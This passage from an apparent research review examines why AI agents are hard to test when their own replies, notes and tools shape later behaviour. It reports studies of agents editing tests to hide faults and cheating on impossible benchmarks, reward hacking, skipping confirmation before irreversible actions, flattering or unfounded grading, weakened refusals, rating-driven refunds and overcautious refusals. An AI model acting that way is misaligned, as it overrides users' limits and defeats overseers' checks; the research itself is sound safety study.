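No test can cover every context, so the tester has to sample the ones that will occur, and which ones occur depends partly on what the agent does. An agent that saves one of ten possible notes after each of 20 sessions can end up with any of 10²⁰ sequences of notes. A small sample is enough if most of these sequences lead to similar behaviour, but if a few lead to serious failures, the tester needs to know how likely the agent is to produce them.

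*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) makes this argument precise for systems that learn by imitating an expert. It considers a fixed policy, meaning a rule that chooses an action in each situation and never changes. If the policy errs with probability ε in the situations the expert would encounter, its expected loss over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as εT², because a mistake can take it into situations the expert never reached, where its error rate may be much higher. If its error rate stayed at ε, it would make an average of εT mistakes. With ε at 0.1% and T at 100, εT is 0.1 and εT² is 10.

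Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence, using each answer to work out the next. When the program is given the correct previous answer, it errs 1% of the time, so a test of 100 steps finds about one mistake. When it has to use its own previous answer, its answers stay wrong after a mistake until another mistake cancels the first, and the average rises to about 29 wrong answers in 100. The program is the same function in both cases, but the test supplied correct previous answers, which the program doesn't always have when it relies on its own.

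The worst case occurs only when mistakes are hard to undo. Ross and colleagues prove that if a policy has error rate ε in the situations it produces itself, and each mistake adds at most u to the later cost, the total extra cost is at most uεT. If a good policy could recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is small. Recovery therefore has the same effect here as in the tipping example.

Williams and colleagues measured how much self-written context matters in ordinary chat. They had GPT-5.4 continue conversations that GPT-5.2 had helped to write, and then conversations that GPT-5.4 had helped to write itself. If the simulation had otherwise matched real use perfectly, the choice of conversations would have made predicted rates wrong by at most a factor of about 2.5. Their larger errors came mostly from differences between the simulated and real environments. The largest was in predicting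 how often the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2.

So for testing the next reply in a chat, contexts from a similar model are an adequate substitute, and the coverage problem is mild. That result may not hold for an agent with months of notes. Williams and colleagues generated one reply per conversation and acknowledge that this may miss how a model and a user adapt to each other over several turns. They also caution against relying on old conversations when a new model gains new tools or permissions. A tester cannot choose the right contexts for such an agent without knowing how it behaves over time. The agent can still be tested, because the tester can let it run and examine it in the contexts it produces.

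### What a perfect record of behaviour leaves open

A change in the environment can make a forecast fail even when the agent has no memory and the tester has unlimited data. Bellot, Richens and Everitt prove this for an idealised agent in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (ICML 2025). They assume that the agent acts as if it had a model of cause and effect in the world, and that it always takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the results of every decision in the original environment. The tester knows those results exactly, including the utility, but cannot look inside the agent.

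The observer wants to know what the agent will do after something in the environment changes. Bellot and colleagues call the agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

Their running example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Patients fall into five equally common types, two of which have healthy blood pressure. The AI knows exactly how often each treatment works for patients with healthy blood pressure and for the others. Doctors then add a second drug that gives every patient healthy blood pressure. Under one causal model, treatment 1 now works for four of the five types and treatment 0 for only one. Under another, treatment 0 works for four and treatment 1 for two. Both models fit all the earlier data perfectly,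 so the observer cannot tell which one the AI uses or which treatment it will choose.

Their first theorem gives the exact condition for ruling a decision out when the change sets some variable Z to a known value z. If the outcome Y is either good (1) or bad (0) and the agent has no other information about the case, the observer can rule out decision b in favour of decision a exactly when

P_a(Z = z, Y = 1) + P_b(Z = z, Y = 0) > 1.

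Here P_a(Z = z, Y = 1) is the share of all cases under decision a in which Z already had the value z and the outcome was good. The condition comes from assuming the worst about what the observer has not seen. The old data show what each decision does in cases where Z already had the value z, but in all other cases the agent's model might imply that a always fails and b always works.

For the medical AI, the sum is 0.6 when the observer tries to rule out treatment 0 and 0.2 for treatment 1, so both remain possible. Without data, the advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 under the AI's own model could lie between −1 and 1. The data narrow that range to between −0.4 and 0.8. The condition is easier to meet when the new situation was already common. If 90% of patients had healthy blood pressure from the start, treatment a might succeed in 80% of all cases within that group and treatment b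 fail in 50%. The sum would then be 1.3, and the observer could be certain that the agent would not choose b.

The paper also shows that observing the agent in several environments narrows the range further, and that data on how the inputs have changed can help. But if the agent learns that some part of the environment works differently and doesn't learn how, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the earlier data were.

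Real agents satisfy these assumptions only roughly, and relaxing them makes prediction harder. When Bellot and colleagues allowed the medical AI's model to be slightly wrong about the original environment, the lower limit on treatment 1's advantage fell from −0.4 to −0.55. But the theorem considers every causal model that fits the data, even contrived ones, and a real language model may generalise in more regular ways, as the forecasts by Williams and colleagues suggest. The theorem therefore limits what an observer can guarantee from behaviour alone, and a forecaster who accepts some risk of error may do better.

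The theorem does not require the agent to learn or remember anything after release. Deleting an agent's notes would return it to the state that testers examined, but if the agent has rewritten a codebase or changed its customers' habits, it would still be acting in an environment they did not examine. If testers can anticipate such a change, they can recreate the changed environment and observe the agent in it instead of extrapolating.

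## Does a single conversation already depend on its own history?

An ordinary chat changes only the model's context, but that context includes the model's earlier replies, so a single conversation is already a small feedback loop. Researchers can cheaply run thousands of these conversations and measure how much a reply depends on what came before it.

### From one reply to the next

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured how three behaviours persist: refusal, hallucination (here, any wrong answer to a factual question) and sycophancy (deferring to the user's opinion against the facts). They took questions from six published datasets and placed similar ones next to each other. Three open-weight models, with 8 to 20 billion parameters, each went through 100 conversations of 20 turns per dataset. A program labelled whether each reply showed the behaviour by searching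 it for telltale phrases or correct answers.

Simhi and colleagues treat a conversation as a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. Here there are two states: the reply shows the behaviour (+) or it doesn't (−). The trace of the chain's transition matrix is the sum of the two probabilities of staying in the same state:

P(+ | +) + P(− | −).

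If the previous reply made no difference, the trace would be 1. For example, a model that refuses 70% of requests regardless of history refuses with probability 0.7 after a refusal and complies with probability 0.3 after complying, so the trace is 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. A trace above 1 means that behaviour tends to persist. The excess over 1 is the matrix's second eigenvalue, λ₂, which with two states equals P(+ | +) − P(+ | −), the difference that one reply makes to the next.

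The trace averaged 1.31. It was highest for refusal, at 1.57 and 1.59 on the two sets of unsafe requests, and lowest for hallucination, at 1.12 and 1.13. Sycophancy was in between, at 1.14 and 1.33.

The refusal figures for one set, SORRY-Bench, show what such a number means. On average, the models refused with probability 0.90 after a refusal and complied with probability 0.67 after complying, so they refused with probability 0.33 after complying. The long-run refusal rate r has to satisfy

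r = 0.90r + 0.33(1 − r),

which gives r = 0.33/0.43, or about 77%. The models actually refused 73% of the time, so the chain is a fair approximation. The effect of a single reply shrinks by a factor of λ₂ = 0.57 at every turn:

| Turns later | Chance of refusal if the model refused | Chance of refusal if it complied | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 33% | 57 |
| 2 | 84% | 52% | 32 |
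| 3 | 81% | 63% | 19 |
| 5 | 78% | 72% | 6 |
| 10 | 77% | 76% | 0.4 |

In this model, a reply strongly affects the next two or three turns but has almost no effect after ten. Every conversation approaches the same refusal rate, unlike Pólya's urns, which each settle at a different share. In real conversations, the effect lasts somewhat longer than the table implies, because Simhi and colleagues found that replies two and three turns back still had a small influence of their own.

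However, a high trace doesn't prove that the earlier reply caused the later one. Similar questions were placed next to each other, so even a model with no memory would refuse several dangerous requests in a row and then answer several milder ones. Simhi and colleagues checked this with one model, Llama-3.1-8B, by comparing its answers to the same question after different preceding replies. The probabilities of repeating the previous behaviour then added up to only 1.17 and 1.05 on the two refusal sets. The sums for sycophancy, 1.20 and 1.13, were closer to the original figures. These results come from one model and a smaller pool of questions, but they suggest that much of the apparent persistence of refusals came from the order of the questions.

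When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions so that the topic changed at every turn, the average trace fell to 1.06. They conclude that carryover depends on a coherent topic. But shuffling also separates similar questions, which could itself explain the drop.

A simpler result shows directly that history matters. Some questions came up in several conversations, and for 9% to 33% of them, depending on the set, Llama-3.1-8B showed the behaviour in some of its answers but not in others. The model always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling cannot explain the difference. A test that asks each question once in a new session would have recorded only one of these answers.

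In each of the three models, Simhi and colleagues also averaged the internal activations at the start of replies that showed a behaviour and at the start of replies that didn't, then measured the angle between the two averages. It ranged from 34 to 67 degrees for refusal but only from 6 to 14 degrees for hallucination. Across the 18 combinations of model and question set, the angle and the trace had a rank correlation of 0.78. Simhi and colleagues call this a "geometric trap", in which a model's activations have to turn further for it to leave its current behaviour. But when conversations jumped between topics, the traces fell almost to 1 while the angles barely changed, so a wide angle alone is not enough to keep a conversation in one state.

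### Taking back a false claim

A conversation shows hysteresis if a user pushes the model towards a wrong answer, then withdraws the push, and the model doesn't return to its earlier behaviour. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions. Over several turns, a scripted user argued for one wrong answer, at first mildly and then insistently. The user then told the model to ignore these arguments and answer from factual knowledge.

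Shnaidman's measure, the hysteresis gap, is

Δ = p_after(w) − p_clean(w),

where w is the wrong answer that the user argued for, p_after(w) is its probability after the withdrawal, and p_clean(w) is its probability in a conversation without any pressure. Subtracting the clean probability matters because some wrong answers are tempting anyway.

Seven open-weight models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, each answered 500 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 500 from MMLU-Pro, which contains harder questions from many fields. The table gives the average probability of the wrong answer on MMLU-Pro for four of the models.

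| Model | No pressure | Under pressure | After the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.1% | 92.5% | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1% | 97.1% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.4% | 95.7% | 35.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 9.1% | 91.5% | 75.0% |

After the pressure and its withdrawal, Mistral-7B gave wrong answers to 80% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. On TruthfulQA, the two larger Qwen models recovered almost fully, with gaps of 0.011 and 0.037, so the effect depends on both the questions and the model.

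Shnaidman ruled out several simpler explanations. A neutral conversation of the same length left no gap. Conversations that only mentioned the wrong answer left gaps of 0.05 to 0.17, compared with an average of 0.30 after pressure. When Shnaidman shuffled the answer letters, the models followed the wrong answer's text to its new letter.

Shnaidman then compared ways of repairing the conversation on 14 model-benchmark pairs, from seven models and two benchmarks. A pair counted as recovered only if five averages returned almost to their clean values. For example, the gap could be at most 0.025.

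| Repair | Pairs recovered |
|---|---|
| User asks the model to ignore the pressure | 2 of 14 |
| User admits the claim was wrong | 2 of 14 |
| System message warns of incorrect pressure | 2 of 14 |
| Model checks its own answer | 3 of 14 |
| Neutral summary replaces the history | 11 of 14 |
| Restatement of the factual task replaces the history | 12 of 14 |
| Software removes the history | 14 of 14 |

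The standard is strict enough that Qwen2.5-14B fails it on TruthfulQA, although its gap there was small. It is also unsurprising that deletion works, because it gives a model with fixed weights nearly the same input as a clean conversation. The useful finding is that adding instructions did so little while the history remained. Partial deletion wasn't enough either. On five pairs with large gaps, the average gap fell from 0.46 to 0.28 when Shnaidman removed all but the mildest pressure, and it reached zero only when the mildest pressure was removed too.

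Good evidence can make up for a bad conversation history. Shnaidman left the whole conversation in place and added a block of trusted information derived from the benchmark's correct answers. Accuracy rose from 37% to 93%, and the rate at which the models chose the user's wrong answer fell from 41% to 4%. This improvement is an upper bound, since a real assistant rarely has a source known to contain the answer.

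All seven models are small by current standards, and Shnaidman read off the probability of each answer letter without letting the models reason first. Larger models may therefore recover better, although the 14-billion-weight Qwen model did no better than the 7-billion one. Simhi and colleagues tested two larger models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on hallucination and sycophancy, which provides some indirect evidence. The highest traces, 1.23 for GPT-5 and 1.40 for Claude, came when users gave a correct answer but said they were usually wrong. When users confidently asserted a wrong answer, the traces were 1.05 and 0.99, so the previous reply made almost no difference. These experiments measured ordinary carryover without a withdrawal, so they don't show whether a large model would pass Shnaidman's test.

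### A model's own errors

The pressured conversations contained the models' own replies as well as the user's claims. Shnaidman points out that the experiment cannot separate the user's influence from a model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written.

The running-sum experiment by Sinha and colleagues isolated the influence of a model's own record. They found that models make more errors after earlier errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. The difficulty of handling a long context doesn't fully explain the effect, and it also occurred in larger models. Reasoning before each answer probably helps because the model recomputes the answer and relies less on the pattern in its record. Reasoning doesn't remove every kind of carryover, since Simhi and colleagues still measured a trace of 1.23 for one form of sycophancy in GPT-5 with a low level of reasoning.

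Self-conditioning doesn't require any reaction from the world, but in 2024 Pan, Jones and colleagues described a loop that does, in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means achieving a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The term usually refers to training, as when Composer learned to make invalid tool calls, but Pan and colleagues showed that a model with fixed weights can do something similar as feedback accumulates in its context. For example, an agent whose task is to increase engagement on Twitter might read its earlier posts and write more controversial ones, which would raise both engagement and toxicity.

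Pan and colleagues studied two ways this can happen. In output refinement, the model keeps revising a piece of work in response to feedback. In policy refinement, it changes how it approaches the task. They argued that tests on fixed sets of inputs miss the worst behaviour because they leave out the rounds of feedback that produce it.

Anthropic later measured reward hacking on coding tasks that it had secretly made impossible, for instance by putting a bug in the test. According to Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the model hacked 51% of these tasks, or 19% when instructed not to. Reward hacking can therefore be common within a single session. But the figures don't separate early steps from late ones, so they don't show whether accumulating feedback makes it more likely.

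### One different token

Carryover moves conversations in a particular direction, such as towards more refusals or more errors. A conversation can also be sensitive to its starting point without moving in any particular direction. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, studied this in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights. They added tiny random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, leaving its wording unchanged, and compared the chains of reasoning. The model always chose the most probable token, so all differences came from the noise.

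In about 90% of the pairs, the two runs began with identical text. During that stretch they differed only in the model's internal activations, and the difference sometimes shrank. Then two candidate tokens had nearly equal probabilities, and the noise was enough to give the two runs different tokens. Each run continued from its own token, and the texts quickly diverged. Because the distance between the runs grew in jumps, Jaca and colleagues could not estimate a reliable Lyapunov exponent. They recommend counting the tokens before the first difference instead.

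They also varied how far back the model could look. When each token could attend only to itself, the noise could not spread and the runs never diverged. The runs diverged almost at once with a very short window, and later with a long one. With a medium window, the runs often stayed identical permanently, because the window had filled with identical text by the time the noisy prompt dropped out of it. Forgetting can therefore stabilise a loop if the difference has not already affected the output.

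Similar disturbances occur in ordinary use. Jaca and colleagues cite work from Thinking Machines Lab showing that small rounding differences, which depend on how a server groups requests, can make a model's outputs diverge. So a tester who runs the same conversation twice may get different outputs even with random sampling turned off.

This does not make the model's success rate unpredictable. The study measured distances between texts, and two different chains of reasoning can reach the same answer. As with the doubling rule, a tester may be unable to predict a single run but still forecast the average well. The risk is greater for an agent that acts on its text, because changing one token in a command can make the agent delete a different file, and correcting its reasoning later won't restore that file.

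### Models in conversation with models

Without a person to change the subject, conversations between models often end in a small set of states. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) connected two older models, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2, neither trained to act as an assistant. Each model received only the other's latest text and continued it, for 25 rounds. Of 50 conversations, 35 became repetitive. In one example, an opening about train stations at night turned into a list of local places the speaker liked to visit. Once a phrase began to repeat, both models usually kept copying it, much as GPT-2 does when it writes alone. Because each model could see only one message, the repetition did not depend on a long memory.

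Models trained as assistants show stranger patterns. For its May 2025 system card, Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and told them they were free to do as they liked. In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other effusively and moved on to spiritual themes, and by 30 turns many were exchanging emoji, Sanskrit words or blank messages. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per transcript, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said that it had not trained the model to behave this way. Scott Alexander has suggested that it happens because each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone, so a small initial bias grows with every turn.

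The same state appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of Anthropic's automated alignment tests, even though the model had a specific and sometimes harmful task. In one test, an auditing model was trying to elicit dangerous behaviour, and Claude moved from planning a criminal network to writing mystical verse. Letting the copies end their conversation could prevent the state. They typically stopped after about seven turns, having expressed gratitude but without reaching the emoji or the silence.

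Conversations between copies of later Claude models settle on different topics. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's 2026 tests, lists results from 200 conversations for each of seven models. Consciousness was the most common main topic for Claude Sonnet 4, at about 72%, and for Opus 4, at about 35%. For Opus 4.6 it was whether the model's own statements were a performance, and for Haiku 4.5 it was the conversation itself. According to *Section 7* of the summary, 55% of the conversations between copies of Claude Mythos Preview ended in coherent loops of talk about the conversation, rather than in emoji or bliss. A developer who predicted a newer Claude model's attractor from an older one's would therefore often have been wrong.

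The attractor also appears in models from companies other than Anthropic. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had copies of seven models exchange 60 messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the blissful state within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. Knowing which model was talking was enough to predict the outcome well, but not perfectly. The paper sorts 30 conversations by outcome, five from each of six models, and 21 of them ended in bliss. The four models that usually reached bliss can account for at most 20 of those, so at least one came from a model that usually did not.

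Lopez-Sola and colleagues also tested how such a conversation affects later behaviour by leaving a finished one in the context and then making 300 harmful requests. All five models that had room to improve gave safe replies more often than they did without the conversation, though the gain was marginal for GPT-4.1 nano. History can therefore make a model safer as well as less safe. The spiritual content may not be the cause, because a conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek harder to attack. Grok also became overcautious, refusing about six times as many harmless requests as before.

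The effect of the starting point is less clear. *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes 30-turn conversations between copies of various models, each with five different opening prompts. In one conversation, the copies ended up repeating the lines "Grades are local" and "Different gym, different scale" to each other. The end states were roughly the same across the five prompts, but all five were invitations to talk freely, so they may well lie in the same basin of attraction.

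Ko and Geiping (2026) used more varied openings in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, and turned each message into a vector that represents its meaning. After they removed the differences due to topic, debates between copies of the same model started close together and moved towards regions typical of that model. The same happened when the copies had no side to defend, and when some debates were repeated with different random seeds.

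One of the statistics they offer for this is weaker than it looks. For each model A, they take the mean squared distance between its end points and those of the nearest other model B, and divide it by the spread of A's own end points. They treat a value above 1 as evidence of separate regions, and all eight reported values exceed 1. But the mean squared distance always equals

W_A + W_B + d²,

where W_A and W_B are the spreads of the two sets and d is the distance between their centres. Dividing by W_A can never give less than 1, and two sets with the same centre and equal spread score 2. Four of the eight models score below 2. The repeated runs and the neutral debates are better evidence that the regions exist, and they show tendencies in style and content more than a fixed destination.

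When Ko and Geiping paired different models for debates, each model usually moved towards the region where its partner ends up when debating itself, though some moved further than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly influenced its partners, which picked up habits such as commenting on the debate itself. GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. A developer who tests an agent only against copies of itself could therefore misjudge how it will behave with another company's agent, even if every test conversation ended in the same region.

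## How do an agent's own notes change its later conduct?

If a model's weights are fixed, a conversation stops influencing it when the conversation ends, which is why removing the history repaired every one of Shnaidman's cases. When an agent has persistent memory, ending the conversation is no longer enough, because its saved notes carry part of one session into the next. These notes are often the agent's own summary rather than the user's words.

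### Writing, storing, retrieving and acting

After a task, the agent writes notes and the software stores them. When another task arrives, the software either loads the notes automatically, as Claude Code does, or retrieves the entries that most resemble the new task. The agent works on the task with these notes in its context, then writes new notes based on the outcome.

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examined this cycle in three agents that save complete solutions. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on networked devices. For each new task, the software retrieved the one to four most similar earlier tasks and their solutions. The more closely a stored task matched the new one, the more closely the agent's answer resembled the stored solution. Xiong and colleagues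 call this experience-following. It lets an agent reuse good work, but it also spreads mistakes, because a copied mistake can be saved as another example.

An agent's performance could depend heavily on its rule for what to store. With a fixed set of 100 examples, the records agent answered 16.9% of questions correctly. It answered 13.0% correctly when it also saved everything it did, and 38.9% when it saved only answers that matched the known solution. The corresponding figures for the driving agent were 40.5%, 32.5% and 50.9%, while the network agent stayed between 60% and 63%. Every version of an agent began with the same model and the same memory, so testing them before they had saved anything could not have told them apart.

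Other agents store rules drawn from experience. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) explains why deleting a bad rule may not get rid of it. The rule shapes the agent's actions, which the software records. When the agent later looks through those records for lessons, it may write the same rule again. The paper reports statistical associations between earlier and later rules that fit this account but don't prove that the earlier rules caused the later ones.

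A note can also be accurate about the original task but wrong in scope. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) says that an agent overgeneralises when writing a note if the note's wording covers situations where the lesson of the original session isn't warranted. Suppose a user waives confirmation for deleting a scratch file, and the agent writes "do not ask for confirmation". An agent that follows this note exactly will skip confirmation on every later task. If 30% of those tasks need confirmation, it will get that 30% wrong.

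An agent can also overgeneralise when it reads its notes. It may have a note that keeps the original limits, or even a full transcript of the session, and still apply the lesson in a situation x outside both sc(H) and sc(m).

### Permission for a chore

Liang and colleagues tested five Claude models and GPT-5.6 with notes from harmless sessions. In the autonomy experiments, each model did 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file or revoking an unused development token. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with one of six remarks like "you don't need to keep asking me." The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. Pairing each chore with each remark gave 120 sessions per model.

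The researchers then loaded the notes into new sessions with unrelated, simulated tasks. A model rated the stakes on a ten-point scale, with a median of 2 for the chores and 9 for the new tasks. In 200 of these tasks, the agent could discover a reason to consult the user before doing something irreversible. The table shows the share of episodes in which it went ahead without asking, averaged over coding and everyday tasks.

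| Model | No memory | Transcript of the chore | Agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 11% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 16% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.8% | 2% | 5% |

In one task, the user asked Sonnet 4.6 to apply a month-end payment configuration that would have sent about $1.2 million to an unverified account. The agent questioned the account in all ten attempts without memory, but applied the configuration in all ten when it had a note from a session about deleting benchmark results. The effect was about as strong in everyday tasks, such as cancelling a care visit, as in coding tasks, even though every note came from a coding task.

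Another 100 tasks are evidence that the agent wasn't only doing as the user had asked. In these tasks, the user was unavailable, and the agent could find the problem by running an optional check that would have interrupted nobody. Notes still raised the rate of unsafe actions from below 1% to at least 66% for Sonnet 4.6 and at least 35% for Opus 4.7, despite an explicit instruction in the system prompt to be careful with risky or irreversible actions. Remarks that didn't mention confirmation had similar effects. After a user had said "you should prioritize speed here", Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in 51% to 72% of episodes, depending on the set of tasks.

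Liang and colleagues designed the tasks to expose this failure and loaded one short memory automatically, whereas a deployed agent may choose from hundreds of entries. Their rates therefore don't estimate how often this failure occurs in ordinary use. They do show that a model's behaviour after one chore can differ from its behaviour when tested as a fresh instance, by a factor of about 160 for Sonnet 4.6.

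### Kindness, rigour and failing tests

Notes can change an agent's judgement as well as its caution. In another experiment, users either described a painful event and asked for kindness, or complained that lenient feedback had let them down and asked for rigour. Each model wrote ten notes for each type of request, then assessed unrelated work that it believed was the user's.

After requests for kindness, all five Claude models became more likely to prefer the user's poem to a better one, by 26 to 35 percentage points. Sonnet 4.6 went from 21% to 55%, and it also missed errors in 29% of incorrect mathematical solutions, up from 22%. One user who had failed an exam said that criticism of a bicycle repair would be too much to bear that night. With the resulting note, Opus 4.7 approved the user's claim that 66/1326 equals 12/221, when it equals 11/221.

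Requests for rigour had the opposite effect, and often a larger one. Without memory, the models found fault with at most 4% of 40 sound arguments. With the notes, Sonnet 5 found fault with 65%, Opus 4.7 with 60%, Fable 5 with 54% and Opus 4.8 with 46%. All five models also gave lower grades to correct olympiad proofs. Whether a user gets flattery or unfounded criticism may therefore depend on what they asked for on a bad evening months earlier.

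In the last set of experiments, an agent repeatedly found a software test that failed because it was out of date. The program being tested was correct and read-only, so the right repair was to update the test. After ten such sessions, Liang and colleagues reversed the situation in 50 new cases, where the test was correct and the read-only program had a fault, such as a permission check that gave administrator rights to an unknown role. Changing the test in these cases would hide the fault.

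They also used ImpossibleBench, whose programming tasks come with tests that contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The instructions forbade changing the tests. The table shows both results, with two ways of counting for ImpossibleBench.

| Model | Faults hidden, without and with notes | Rise in cheating, all runs | Cheating in finished runs, without and with notes |
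|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11%, 78% | 4 points | 60%, 60% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3%, 82% | 16 points | 30%, 49% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12%, 77% | 19 points | 88%, 95% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5%, 41% | 45 points | 60%, 95% |
| Fable 5 | 0%, 5% | 1 point | 22%, 34% |

Over all runs, Opus 4.8's cheating rose from 29% without notes to 74% with them, mostly because it edited the tests more often (68% of runs, up from 21%). Fable 5's rose only from 18% to 19%. These figures count a run that reached the 300-message limit as honest. Comparing them with the rates for finished runs implies that Fable 5 finished about four-fifths of its runs without notes but just over half with them. Among finished runs, its cheating rose by half. Opus 4.7 finished more runs with notes, which explains most of its 19-point rise over all runs. Neither count is clearly the right one, since a note that suggests a way to cheat can also affect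 whether a run finishes. Fable 5's cheating rose less than Opus 4.8's on both measures, but notes had "almost no effect" on it only when all runs are counted.

The edits were hard to spot, and a scan for deleted tests would have found nothing. When agents hid a fault, 79% of the altered tests made the same call as before, with only the expected result changed to match the fault. For the permission check, most altered tests now required that an unknown role be able to delete data, so they would fail if a programmer later fixed the fault.

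Each model had only six notes at each stage, so the rates are less certain than one would expect from 600 episodes. Opus 4.8 hid 7% of faults after one repair session, 8% after five, 41% after ten and 18% after fifteen. A single unusual note can move a rate by up to 17 points. Opus 4.8 may have changed its behavior between the tenth and fifteenth sessions, or it may just have written a few worse notes in one set. The second possibility would also make forecasting harder, because identical copies given identical work could end up behaving differently.

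### Why reading the notes did not reveal the danger

An agent's notes can record broader permissions than the user gave. Liang and colleagues had a model rate the scope of each permission from 0, for one action on one occasion, to 4, for general permission that includes irreversible actions affecting other people. Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than the user's instruction, by about two levels on average, so the error arose when the notes were written.

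Yet the ratings hardly predicted whether the agents acted unsafely. Notes at level 2 or below led to unsafe actions in 79% of episodes, compared with 86% for notes at level 4. Deleting only the broadest notes would have left most of the danger in place.

An agent can overgeneralise even from a narrow text. Transcripts contain no broadened wording, but they still raised Sonnet 4.6's rate of unsafe actions to 33%. When the agent had to apply a batch of supposedly reviewed decisions, one of them harmful, it acted unsafely about 83% of the time with either a transcript or a note. Similar text also affects models differently. Between 69% and 94% of each Claude model's notes stated a standing rule, but the rate of unsafe actions ranged from 5% for Fable 5 to 80% for Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.6 wrote standing rules in only 15% of its notes, and its unsafe actions still increased in all four comparisons.

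The wording of a note has some effect. When the memory file already contained a long, unrelated profile of the user, Sonnet 4.6 wrote fewer standing rules and its average rate fell from 80% to 53%. The notes that stated a rule were as harmful as before. So the presence of a rule may be a useful warning, even if how broad the rule looks is not. A tester has to give a note to the agent that will use it and observe the result to find out what the note does. A filter for malicious content won't help, because none of these notes came from an attacker.

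Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, describe a similar case without an attacker. After weeks of routine work with service configurations, a programming assistant writes a health-check script and saves a note on the procedure. Later it follows the note and exposes credentials.

### One refund

Memory can also weaken a model's refusals. Shao and colleagues had an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of ordinary programming tasks and save strategies from its attempts. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before the tasks, and 54.4% with the saved strategies in its context. The share of requests that produced working harmful code rose much less, from 0.6% to 20.6%. The agent neither refused the remaining 25% of requests nor produced working harmful code for them, so the fall in refusals overstates the increase in harm.

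Another test used 40 hand-written cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which the agent's memories showed which of its past actions had earned good ratings. In one case, a medical agent with a record of successful reassurance told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the action with the best record over the user's or the company's interests in more than 60% of cases. Without the memories, none of the models did so.

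The researchers supplied the history in those cases, but let it develop in one longer experiment. A customer-service agent based on Qwen2.5-72B dealt with simulated users for 100 rounds, answering ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its safety was stable up to round 50 and collapsed at round 60. The logs show that between those two tests the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings.

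Of the results on agent memory, this one comes closest to showing a single event deciding an agent's trajectory. Testing the agent at round 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 would have given no warning. If the customer had given a low rating, or had never asked, the agent might have remained safe for much longer. Similarly, an agent doesn't write a note about pnpm if the programmer never objects to npm.

But this is only one run, and ten queries per checkpoint are too few to rule out a gradual decline, since even ten safe answers are compatible with an unsafe rate of up to 26%. The logs also don't establish that the refund caused the collapse. The agent had other experiences in those ten rounds, and without that refund, a later one might have had the same effect. Researchers could test this by copying the agent at round 50 and giving half the copies the high rating and the other half a low one. If only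 the first group collapsed, the refund would be decisive. If both groups collapsed within a few dozen rounds, the collapse would be nearly inevitable and only its timing would depend on chance.

The Brief's *Memory makes AI agents less safe over time* (2026) summarises experiments by Al-Tawaha and colleagues across three scenarios and eight types of memory. In these experiments, violations became more common as memory grew, because of the accumulated content rather than the order in which the agent encountered it. Where that holds, a tester can estimate the risk from the amount and type of stored material without reconstructing the exact history.

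### Tools and workflows

An agent's state also includes the programs it has written for itself. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, and the agent could write a tool during it and save it. The second involved a security risk. For instance, an agent might write a program to unpack archive files and then use it on an archive built to overwrite a system file. Across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks went wrong. In about half of these failures the tool was faulty, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool carelessly.

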